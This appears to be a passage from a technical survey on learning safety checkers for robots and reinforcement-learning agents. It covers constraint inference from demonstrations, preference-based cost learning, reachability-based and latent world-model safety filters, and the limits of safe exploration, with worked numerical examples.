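The adaptive method measures the accuracy on each class during training and gives more weight to the class with the lower accuracy. It had the highest overall accuracy, 82.2%, and caught far more unsafe actions than training with fixed weights did. But it missed 13.6% of unsafe actions, compared with 8.9% for the version trained only on labelled examples. Whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is, since equal accuracy on both classes is a sensible goal only if missing an unsafe action is about as harmful as rejecting a safe one.

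Synthetic examples can also have the wrong label. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* makes slightly altered copies of recorded pairs and gives each copy its original's label. That label is usually right, but it can be wrong near the safety limit. If the warehouse robot's jolt limit is 2, an altered copy of a manoeuvre with a jolt of 1.95 may have a jolt of 2.05 and still be labelled "safe". *MobileGrail* (2026), a checker for agents that operate phones, reduces such errors by recording what each action actually did. It keeps a run as an unsafe example only if some effect went beyond what the user had authorised. It then pairs that run with a harmless one that performs the same operation, for instance at the user's request.

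### Labels from large models

Large models can also replace human annotators. In *StepGuard*, the generator supplies the labels, and GPT-5.4 writes the explanations that the checker learns to imitate. Zheng and colleagues discard any explanation that contradicts its label, but they acknowledge that the data may still reflect the large models' errors and blind spots.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces manual cost labels in training with scores from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text and rates a robot's situation against a written rubric. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, the total safety cost averaged 57% lower than with SafeVLA, an earlier method. ShieldVLA also changes how the robot learns from the scores, so this figure does not measure how good the labels are.

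*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compares how well three vision-language models predict unsafe situations in three robot case studies, with 16 settings for how much of the recent past the models see. The models could give useful warnings before unsafe events, but the best configuration depended on the safety objective. The tests used recorded data, and better handling of rare unsafe situations remains future work.

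Rare violations are also the hardest to audit. If a person checks 300 random pairs that a model has labelled safe and finds no violation, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such pairs are unsafe. Showing that the share is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks, or 67 hours at 0.8 seconds each.

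## Can the constraint be inferred when nobody labels violations?

A program can sometimes infer a constraint by watching someone who already respects it. Suppose a forklift driver always carries crates along an aisle by the wall, although cutting through the packing area would be faster. If the driver wants to finish quickly, something must rule out the faster route, perhaps because people work there. When an expert never takes a route that would earn more reward, that is therefore evidence of a constraint.

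Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that the program knows the reward and how the environment works, and that an expert chooses each route with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Without any constraint, the driver would choose among three routes like this:

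| Route | Reward | e^reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 |
| Aisle | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Outer lane | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 |

The driver takes the aisle. Forbidding the short cut raises the probability of this choice from 0.21 to 0.50, while forbidding the outer lane raises it only to 0.27, so a ban on the short cut is the more likely constraint. In general, the best single constraint is the one that removes the most probability from the alternatives without ruling out anything the expert did.

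Forbidding both alternatives raises the probability of the expert's choice to 1. Likelihood alone therefore favours a checker that rejects everything the expert didn't do, so the method needs a penalty on extra constraints or a rule for when to stop adding them.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how reliably the expert pursues the reward. The model can multiply every reward by a factor β, which is higher for more consistent experts. With β = 3, an unconstrained driver would take the aisle only 5% of the time, so choosing the aisle is much stronger evidence of a constraint on the short cut.

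### Adding constraints one at a time

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers constraints that each forbid a single state, action or feature of the environment. It repeatedly adds the constraint that removes the most remaining probability. This greedy search can miss the best combination, but its first two constraints remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would, and the guarantee never falls below about 63%, however many constraints it adds.

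To decide when to stop, the algorithm uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted behaviour is from the demonstrations. For a driver who always takes the aisle, this is minus the natural logarithm of the aisle's probability. It is 1.55 at the start, 0.69 once the short cut is forbidden, and 0 once the outer lane is forbidden too. With a stopping threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry used, the algorithm would forbid both. If the outer lane had a reward of −2, forbidding it would reduce the divergence by only 0.05, so the algorithm would not forbid it.

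This measure ignores the number of demonstrations. One trip along the aisle is weak evidence that an equally good outer lane is forbidden, because a driver who could use either would pick the aisle half the time. If both were allowed, the chance of ten trips all using the aisle would be about one in a thousand. In simulated tests, the algorithm inferred fewer false constraints when it had more demonstrations.

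Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from walks across the empty space. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares, and it forbade three squares that were free.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

Testing constraints one by one is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a neural network ζ(s, a) whose output should be near 1 for allowed state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones, the reverse of the risk scores used so far. A run's score is the product of its steps' scores, so a single forbidden step rules out the whole run.

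Training alternates between an agent and the network. The agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding the pairs that the network currently forbids. The network's parameters then move in the direction

(average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's runs) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's runs),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to those parameters. This raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes. If both visit a pair equally often, the two effects cancel. In the warehouse, the agent would start with the short cut, the network would learn to forbid it, and the agent would have to find another route. A further term pushes all outputs towards 1, to discourage unnecessary constraints.

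The method needs no equations of motion, but the agent has to try forbidden routes during training, so Anwar and colleagues trained it in simulation. In one test, an agent was meant to circle a track and earned 3 points whenever it entered a marked square. Without a constraint, it stepped back and forth onto the same square. In two other tests, a two-legged and a four-legged robot had to stay out of the region behind a line. Agents trained with the inferred constraints performed about as well as the experts.

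### Treating the agent's steps as unlabelled

Most steps of a forbidden route are harmless. The short cut may begin at the same loading bay and end at the same shelf as the route down the aisle. But inverse constrained reinforcement learning lowers the network's output along the agent's whole route, including the parts it shares with the expert's. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, found that the method could forbid states that the expert had visited.

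One method uses *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier from examples of one class and unlabelled examples that may belong to either class. Here the demonstrated states are known to be safe, and the agent's states could be safe or unsafe. The method keeps only the agent's runs that earn more than a demonstration from the same starting point, since these presumably break the constraint somewhere. It treats states in those runs as unsafe if they are far from every demonstrated state. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the safe and unsafe states, and stores the unsafe examples so that later rounds of training don't erase what the classifier has learned.

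In one experiment, a simulated robot arm could move at up to 0.58 metres per second in each direction, but the demonstrator stayed within 0.48 in one horizontal direction and 0.19 vertically. The program was given 30 demonstrations and was not told that the constraint was a separate limit for each direction. An agent trained with the inferred constraint broke the true limits on 3.47% of steps, compared with 28.1% for inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Both figures are averages over eight runs, with standard deviations of 3.26 and 19.2 percentage points.

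The labels depend heavily on the distance threshold, which was 0.01 in this experiment. If the fastest demonstrated vertical speed was 0.19 and the other speeds matched, a step at 0.25 would become an unsafe example while one at 0.195 would stay unlabelled. A threshold of zero would make almost every step outside the demonstrations an unsafe example, and a very large one would produce no unsafe examples.

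In another experiment, the arm had to avoid tall cylinders, and the program learned where they were from ten demonstrations. The checker caught 94.2% of unsafe positions but was overcautious, since only 47.6% of the positions it rejected were unsafe. The arm still reached its goals and entered the forbidden region on just 0.47% of steps. In a more crowded workspace, that many false alarms could block every path to the goal.

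### Building caution into the agent's value estimates

An agent can also learn from demonstrations without anyone recovering the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking an action in a state. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a second network to estimate the probability φ that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. It then replaces the task reward with

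φ × task reward + (1 − φ) × log φ.

With a task reward of 1, a familiar state with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89 and an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. Because the calculation applies to each step separately, an agent that has left familiar states can still earn more by returning to them. A large reward in an unfamiliar state could outweigh the risk, so another term in the training loss discourages Q values there from exceeding the estimated value at the closest demonstrated state.

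Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations, controlled by keyboard, on each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table gives each method's average safety cost, with its average reward in brackets. The variational method is a version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning that estimates a probability distribution over constraints. The imitation method rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrations.

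| Task | Human | No constraint | SafeQIL | Variational | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 (11.4) | 49.2 (27.5) | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 44.8 (7.2) |
| Circle | 0 (24.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.0 (11.9) |
| Button | 0 (14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 98.2 (0.1) |
| Push | 0 (7.5) | 245.4 (1.5) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 88.0 (0.8) |

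SafeQIL had a lower cost than the original inverse constrained reinforcement learning on every task. The variational method was safer than SafeQIL on three tasks, but it failed at two of them, Button and Push. None of the methods came close to the human's zero cost on all four tasks, even though they learned only from safe demonstrations. The results come from only three training runs per method, and SafeQIL's cost on Button had a standard deviation of 73.

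### Comparing whole runs

People may find it easier to say which of two runs was worse than to demonstrate a good one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a cost function from such comparisons. Their method also needs each run to be labeled safe or unsafe overall, but nobody has to find the step that made a run unsafe.

Let Ĉ be the total learned cost of a run. The usual Bradley–Terry model of preferences gives the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 as

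1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂)).

If run 1's cost is one unit lower than run 2's, the probability that run 1 is preferred is 0.73. Training adjusts the costs to make the recorded preferences likely. The safety labels set the limit at zero, so safe runs should have costs of zero or less and unsafe runs positive costs.

A model can rank every run correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose the limit on the average cost is 20, nine runs cost 10 each, and one run costs 150. The true average is 24, which is over the limit. A model that learned a cost of 10 for each of the nine runs and 30 for the other would produce the same ranking and the same safety labels, but its average would be 12, which is within the limit.

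Li and colleagues reduce this error with a "dead zone" that pushes the cost of unsafe runs above a margin δ instead of just above zero. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1, the usual loss has a slope of −0.27. With δ = 1 the slope is −0.50, so training raises the cost more strongly. They also reward the model for giving different runs clearly different costs, because an agent learns little from a cost that hardly varies.

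The table compares the paper's method, PbCRL, with an agent that knows the true cost, a standard Bradley–Terry model, and RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost from feedback.

| Method | Goal: return | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Button: return | Button: cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost known | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| PbCRL | 23.41 | 18.50 | 8.73 | 37.51 |
| Bradley–Terry | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
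| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | −2.01 | 4.26 |

PbCRL learns mainly from comparisons collected in advance, then requests a small number of new labels as the agent improves. Without the new labels, its cost on Goal rose to 22.70, which is over the limit. Setting the size of the dead zone to δ = 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues assume that the feedback contains no mistakes or inconsistencies.

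These results concern a cumulative constraint. Feedback on whole runs, like the run-level labels in *Certified Safety Curation*, does not show which step was dangerous, so a low average cost is not evidence that the learned function would work as a per-step checker.

### Several constraints can explain the same behaviour

Demonstrations alone can't identify the exact constraint. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) therefore describes the whole set of cost functions that would explain the expert's behavior. The *advantage* of an action the expert avoids is how much more reward the agent would earn by taking it once and then following the expert's policy, compared with following that policy from the start. If the advantage is positive, the action must carry an extra cost, or the expert would have taken it. If the advantage is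 zero or negative, the smallest cost function that explains the expert's behavior adds no cost to that action.

A safety checker learned this way can miss hazards that the driver had no reason to approach. Suppose the warehouse has an open pit at the end of a corridor that leads nowhere. The driver never goes there, but the reward alone accounts for that, so the program doesn't infer a constraint. If the company later puts a delivery point on the far side of the pit, the checker will let the robot drive into it. Scobee and Sastry saw a harmless version of this in a simulated grid, where their algorithm missed a forbidden diagonal move because it led away from the goal and hardly any agent would have chosen it anyway.

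The size of the cost is also uncertain. If the budget is zero, a cost of 1 and a cost of 100 both rule out the shortcut, so the demonstrations can't show which violation would be worse.

Constraints are harder to infer when the reward is also uncertain, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason most methods assume a known reward. The driver, for example, might take the aisle because it passes the coffee machine. If that raises the aisle's reward from 1 to 3, the driver will choose it 67% of the time even with no constraint. A program that doesn't know about the coffee will wrongly conclude that the short cut is forbidden.

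Experts also make mistakes. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single trip through the packing area gives the constraint "never use the short cut" a likelihood of zero, however often the driver otherwise avoided it. The method therefore requires demonstrations without violations, which somebody has to select. An expert who is safe but inefficient causes the opposite error, because a better route that the driver never noticed looks forbidden. Peng and Billard allow for this by ignoring small differences in reward. With a tolerance of 3% and a demonstration that earns 100 points, a run counts as suspicious only if it earns at least 103.1.

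### Whether an inferred constraint transfers to another robot

An inferred constraint can depend on the demonstrator's abilities. Experts avoid collisions, but they also avoid states where a collision has become unavoidable, and a learner that sees only the demonstrations can't distinguish between the two. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm deliberately extends a constraint in this way by forbidding any action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions.

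Which states are too late depends on the vehicle. Suppose a forklift travels towards a shelf at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so a careful driver is never closer than that at full speed, and the program may infer that being closer is forbidden. The same rule has different effects on robots with other brakes:

| Braking, in metres per second squared | Stopping distance | Effect of the inferred 2-metre rule |
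|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 m | False alarms between 0.5 and 2 m |
| 1 | 2 m | Correct |
| 0.5 | 4 m | Missed violations between 2 and 4 m |

The checker is useful on the original forklift because it intervenes while there is still time to brake, but on the robot with weak brakes it accepts states from which a crash is certain. The true constraint, "do not hit the shelf", would transfer to all three robots, but each would have to compute its own stopping distance.

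Physical limits cause a similar confusion. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 kilometres per hour because of the law and never accelerates faster than 4 metres per second squared because its engine can't. Their method treats both as constraints. The speed limit also applies to other cars, but the acceleration limit may not.

Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraint learned from the four-legged robot to the same robot with two legs disabled and to a simple point-like robot, and both agents matched expert performance. But the true constraint was only a line that the robots were not allowed to cross, and for the point-like robot the network's only input was position. Without speed as an input, the network could not learn that the safe distance grows with speed, so this test could not reveal the braking problem. Peng and Billard moved the starting points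 and goals of a robot arm that had learned to avoid a group of cups, and it still avoided them. The arm was the same, so this test shows that the constraint transferred to a new task, but not that it would transfer to a robot that moves differently.

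## How can a checker account for harm that comes several steps later?

A car is 3 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 4 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second every second, and it has no room to steer around the wall. The car has not touched anything, so it breaks no limit now. But a car needs v² / (2b) metres to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking rate, which here is 16 / 4 = 4 metres. Even with full braking, it hits the wall one second later at 2 metres per second.

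*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) calls a state "irrecoverable" when no later action can prevent a crash. A checker therefore has to reject the earlier action that would make the crash unavoidable. It can identify that action by estimating either the highest future cost or the probability of eventual failure.

### The worst moment of the best possible future

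Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, gives each state-action pair a value V. This is the highest cost that the system will meet at any step if every later action is as good as possible:

V(s, a) = max{ c(s, a), min over a′ of V(s′, a′) }

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The checker accepts the pair if V(s, a) ≤ ω. The formula takes a maximum over time because good behaviour later cannot undo a crash, and a minimum over actions because it assumes that the agent will do its best from then on. (Robotics papers usually work with a safety margin instead of a cost. Negative numbers then mean danger, and the maximum and minimum change places.)

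Suppose the car has the same speed but is 5 metres from the wall, and the agent chooses an action once a second. Let the cost be the car's position relative to the wall after each step, so −2 means 2 metres short of it, and let ω be 0. The calculation treats the wall as a line the car can cross, to show how far it would overshoot.

| Action now | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
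| Brake, and keep braking | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Keep the speed, then brake | −1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Both actions leave the car short of the wall after one second, so a one-step checker accepts both. The reachability checker rejects keeping the same speed, because the car would then be 1 metre from the wall and need 4 metres to stop.

With only a few state variables, a program can divide the states into a fine grid and apply the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. For larger systems, engineers train a neural network to approximate V by reinforcement learning. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a discounted version for this, which Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. Written with costs, it is

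V(s, a) = (1 − γ) c(s, a) + γ max{ c(s, a), min over a′ of V(s′, a′) }.

Without the discount, a wrong estimate may never be corrected. For example, a parked car that stays 1 metre short of the wall always has a cost of −1. If the network's first estimate of V is 5, the original formula gives max(−1, 5) = 5 at every update. With γ = 0.9, the first update gives −0.1 + 4.5 = 4.4, and further updates approach the correct value, −1.

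Discounting makes distant harm count for less. In the earlier example, a robot is on a conveyor belt that ends in acid, where it then stays. If the cost is −3 on the belt and 1 in the acid, the true value is 1 everywhere on the belt, since the robot can't get off. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value falls below 0 when the acid is three or more steps away, so the checker accepts a state from which the robot can't avoid the acid, even if the network has learned the formula perfectly. With γ = 0.99, this happens when the acid is 29 or more steps away.

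### The chance of eventual failure

A safety critic suits systems with random outcomes. It estimates the probability that the system will eventually fail. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the pair causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + (1 − c(s, a)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

With γ = 1, this is the probability of a failure at any later step. With a smaller γ it is no longer a true probability. At γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 20 steps gets a score of only 0.12, so a designer who sets the threshold at "20% risk" would accept it. (The terminology varies. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses "safety critic" for a learned reachability value.)

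The critic's risk estimate also depends on which policy is assumed to choose the next action, a′. Suppose an action takes a car onto ice with probability 0.1 and is otherwise harmless. If the safest possible policy then takes over, it still fails half the time on ice, so the action's risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If a careless policy takes over and fails 90% of the time on ice, the risk is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A checker with a threshold of 0.07 should therefore accept the action under the safest policy and reject it under the careless one.

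The risk a critic learns depends on which next action its training update uses. If the update uses the next action from the recorded data, the critic learns the risk under whatever policy produced those data. If it uses the least risky next action, the critic learns the risk under the safest continuation. This lower estimate is appropriate when a safety filter can take over with a good fallback for as long as necessary, but it is too low if the filter blocks one action and then returns control to the careless policy. A critic trained on data from an unskilled early policy will overestimate the risk and raise false alarms once the agent has learned to drive on ice.

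Early safety critics differed mainly in how they used the estimate. Sue and colleagues describe two of them. SQRL, from 2020, trains the critic first, then uses it to restrict a policy that is learning a new task. Recovery RL, from 2021, adds a separate recovery policy so the agent can pursue its task without also learning how to get out of danger. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) describes a third method, Conservative Safety Critics, which uses the estimated probability of failure to decide when to draw another action.

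### Learning from runs that ended in failure

A cruder method, called "intrinsic fear", labels the last few steps before every failure as dangerous and trains an ordinary classifier on those labels. Hsu and colleagues included it in a comparison on six simulated tasks. On two navigation tasks with fixed hazards, it had 14% and 10% as many failures during training as the worst method. On a third navigation task, where the obstacles moved, it had 70% as many, while three standard methods for constrained problems had between 13% and 17%.

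One weakness of this approach is that the number of steps between the point of no return and the harm varies. With the brakes in the opening example, a car moving at 4 metres per second has to start braking when it is one second from the wall at its current speed, while a car moving at 8 metres per second has to start when it is two seconds away.

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid choosing a number of steps. They point out that while failed runs provide examples of pairs that led to harm, nobody can be sure that any other pair is safe, because it might have led to harm on another day. Their classifier F therefore compares pairs from failed runs with pairs from *all* runs:

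F(s, a) = p(s, a | failure) p(failure) / [ p(s, a | failure) p(failure) + p(s, a) ]

Here p(s, a) is how often the pair occurs overall, and p(s, a | failure) is how often it occurs in failed runs. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the pair leads to failure is

p(failure | s, a) = F / (1 − F).

Suppose 20% of the recorded pairs come from failed runs, and driving fast over a wet patch makes up 3% of the pairs in those runs and 1% of all pairs. Then F = 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.01) = 0.375, and the risk is 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. A pair that is equally common in failed runs and overall, such as pulling out of the loading bay, gets the base rate of 0.2. The method therefore doesn't blame harmless steps just because they belong to a run that ended badly. (F can never properly exceed 0.5, which corresponds to certain failure, so Zhang and Guo restrict the network's output to that range.)

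During training, the program ends a run when the predicted risk of the next pair exceeds 0.9, and it subtracts λ times the predicted risk from the reward at every step. To choose λ, the researchers assume that the risk rises in a straight line towards a failure. If it starts at 0.1 and the failure comes at step 100, it reaches 0.9 after about 88 steps. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, their formula then requires λ to be above 15, so that every unsafe run gets less total reward than any safe run.

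The straight line describes the car's risk poorly, because under good braking that risk jumps from 0 to 1 at the stopping distance. Also, ending a run protects only a simulated robot, which the program can reset. A real car would keep going and hit the wall unless the checker handed control to a fallback that could still avoid it.

Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over. It did slightly worse than SMBPO, a method that learns a model of the environment, on two robots and better on the other two. Both methods had far fewer violations for the same return than two methods that only penalise violations. Each method had only three runs. It is unclear how far ahead the classifier can predict a violation. The paper's text describes taking examples from whole failed runs, but its printed algorithm stores only the pair that directly caused each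 violation. A classifier trained that way learns to recognise the last step, and gives earlier warnings only if earlier steps resemble it.

### A filter from ordinary Q-learning

Sue and colleagues show that standard Q-learning can also produce a long-range checker with a suitable reward. Their safety agent receives between 0 and 1 point for each step outside the unsafe region, with more points the further away it is. It receives a large penalty for entering the region, so higher values mean more safety.

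Sue and colleagues make the penalty for a crash grow with time, as 1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ)), so that after discounting it always outweighs the rewards earned before the crash. If γ is 0.99, the penalty for a crash at step 100 is 273 points, which discounting reduces to 100 as seen from the start of the run. The discounted rewards before the crash can add up to as much as 63.4. A fixed penalty of 100 points would shrink to 36.6, so an irrecoverable state could have a positive value and look safe. With the growing penalty and exact values, every safe state is above zero and every irrecoverable state is below it. They prove that a filter never leaves the safe states if it starts in one, accepts actions with positive values and otherwise takes the action with the highest value.

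The learned values were not exact, so the filter used a higher threshold. In a simulation, a car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer had to reach a goal on the far side of a circular obstacle. A parameter search set the threshold at 67.38, and there were no violations over ten training runs with 100 test episodes each. Agents trained with a Lagrangian method or a large penalty in the reward were equally safe, but had average returns of 2.84 and −2.10, compared with 7.08 for the filter. Without any safety measure, the agent earned 46.38 but stayed safe in only 1.7% of episodes.

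The same filter also worked with four policies that had not trained alongside it. It kept three of them, including a random policy, safe in every episode, and the fourth safe in 98.8% of episodes.

The researchers then tested the filter on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats the metal coils inside it. The limb was not allowed to bend more than 30 degrees. Its behaviour is so hard to model that their best learned simulator had a typical error of about 15 degrees, half the permitted range. The filter kept the real limb within the limit, but only with a threshold of 90, which they call very conservative.

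### Reachability in a learned world model

For some failures, there isn't even a usable description of the state. A camera can show that a bag of sweets has spilled, but nobody can easily write a formula for how close the bag is to spilling, or simulate the sweets accurately. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate reachability values inside a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recorded images and actions to predict what will happen next. Their *latent safety filter* has four learned parts:

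1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state, which is a list of numbers (544 of them in one experiment).
2. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
3. A failure classifier scores latent states, using images that people have labelled as showing a failure or not.
4. A value network and a safety policy learn from imagined runs in the world model, using the discounted reachability formula.

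In use, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce and looks up that state's value. If the value is too close to failure, the safety policy takes over. The labels record only whether a failure has already happened, and the reachability calculation identifies the earlier states from which failure is unavoidable.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a steering task simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter received only images and the car's heading, and learned from 2,000 runs of random actions. It missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms on about 2.7% of the safe ones. The learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where the exact controller could. A similar network that received the car's true position avoided it from 246, so most of the difficulty in this task did not come from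 using images.

In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the value network flagged the state as doomed at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28. The table gives the results of 50 trials with each filter. The safety critic is the researchers' version of SQRL, built on the same world model.

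| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter still failed in 10 of 50 trials. It had violations in only one to four fewer trials than the critic, which could be chance. Tightening the critic's threshold almost stopped the robot from doing its job, which is a clearer difference between the two.

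Finally, a real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 150 were deliberate spills. To get a policy that would spill often, the researchers trained one on demonstrations with a bag they had secretly sealed. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter also did not interfere with a careful policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without it.

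A filter of this kind has a fixed definition of failure, so a new constraint normally requires calculating new values. *AnySafe* (2025) gives the network an extra input, an image of the situation to avoid. During training, any recorded image can be that input, so the user can choose the constraint while the robot is in use.

### What the learned versions lose

If the equations of motion and the failure set are correct, every action the exact method accepts leaves at least one acceptable action for the next step. Control theorists call this guarantee forward invariance. If a checker misses a single violation, the guarantee no longer holds, because even a perfect checker can't prevent a crash once the car is 3 metres from the wall.

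A stricter limit would preserve the guarantee if it allowed for the largest error in the learned value. Nakamura and colleagues used margins of 0.4 in the block task and 0.3 with the real arm, and the raised thresholds of Sue and colleagues serve the same purpose. But both groups chose these numbers by practical tuning, without a bound on the error. Nakamura and colleagues say that their filter lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value network can each be wrong. Kushwaha and Biron list a similar open problem for methods that use Lyapunov functions to prove stability, because a proof for the exact function may not hold for a neural network that approximates it.

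Averaging weakens the guarantee too. When the world model's predictions are random, the latent filter uses the expected value of the next state, which can be within the limit even when there is a small chance of unavoidable failure. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could use the worst of several predictions instead.

The most serious errors come from the world model, because the value network relies on its predictions. When the researchers replaced the Skittles with M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three varieties. Changing the colour of the Skittles bag caused no trouble. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without any examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that a car entering the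 area would jump to a safe place outside. A value network trained on such a prediction learns to rate entering as harmless. The paper's filter, UNISafe, therefore treats strong disagreement within an ensemble of predictors as a failure, much as Dyna-SAuR does.

The ensemble doesn't help when its members share an error. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement that UNISafe measures barely changed there, and the car crashed. It also crashed with the method of *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which adjusts the threshold when the value network's output differs from its training target. The output and the target both depend on the same faulty world model, so they can match even when both are wrong.

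Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next real image. When recent predictions have been poor, it searches the area around the new prediction and uses the worst value it finds. This stopped the car in time. They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, by replaying recorded movements that would have missed. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, it prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the search radius, not how often the robot fails. The filter can also adjust only after it has measured an error.

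A value network cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a simulated maze that contained a randomly placed block, visible to the camera. They labelled an action as a hazard if the ball touched the block or a wall during the action or while braking afterwards, so their checkers predicted collisions beyond the action itself, assuming that braking would follow. They set each checker's threshold so that it missed about 2% of all hazards.

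| Encoder | Safe actions refused | Block hazards missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The world model's encoder had learned to predict the ball's movement, and its representation left out the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter based on this encoder classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. The filter based on the separate encoder distinguished them in 86% of pairs.

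With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 48% to about 7%. The two other filters lowered that share further, to 4% and 1%, but largely because they kept stopping the ball. These results come from one maze, and the checkers were classifiers, not reachability values. But Mootz and colleagues prove that the limitation applies to any filter that receives only the latent state and the action, because such a filter can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one with the same latent state.

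## Can a checker be learned without a single violation?

A checker cannot be learned without risking a violation unless something is known in advance. Suppose a robot has to open one of two unmarked valves. One bursts a pipe and the other is harmless, but the robot cannot tell which is which until it turns one. If it picks the left valve with probability p, it bursts the pipe with probability p when the left valve is the dangerous one and 1 − p when the right valve is. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more, so every learning algorithm has at least a 50% chance of bursting the pipe in the worst case. With ten valves, only one of them harmless, the worst-case chance is at least 90%.

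A better algorithm would not help, because the robot cannot observe any difference between the plants beforehand. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls guaranteeing safety without any prior knowledge "an impossible task". *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions.

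The robot could leave both valves alone, but this requires prior knowledge that doing nothing is safe. Methods that guarantee zero violations all assume some such knowledge. They may assume that similar situations have similar costs, that the cost has a simple form, or that a person can answer questions.

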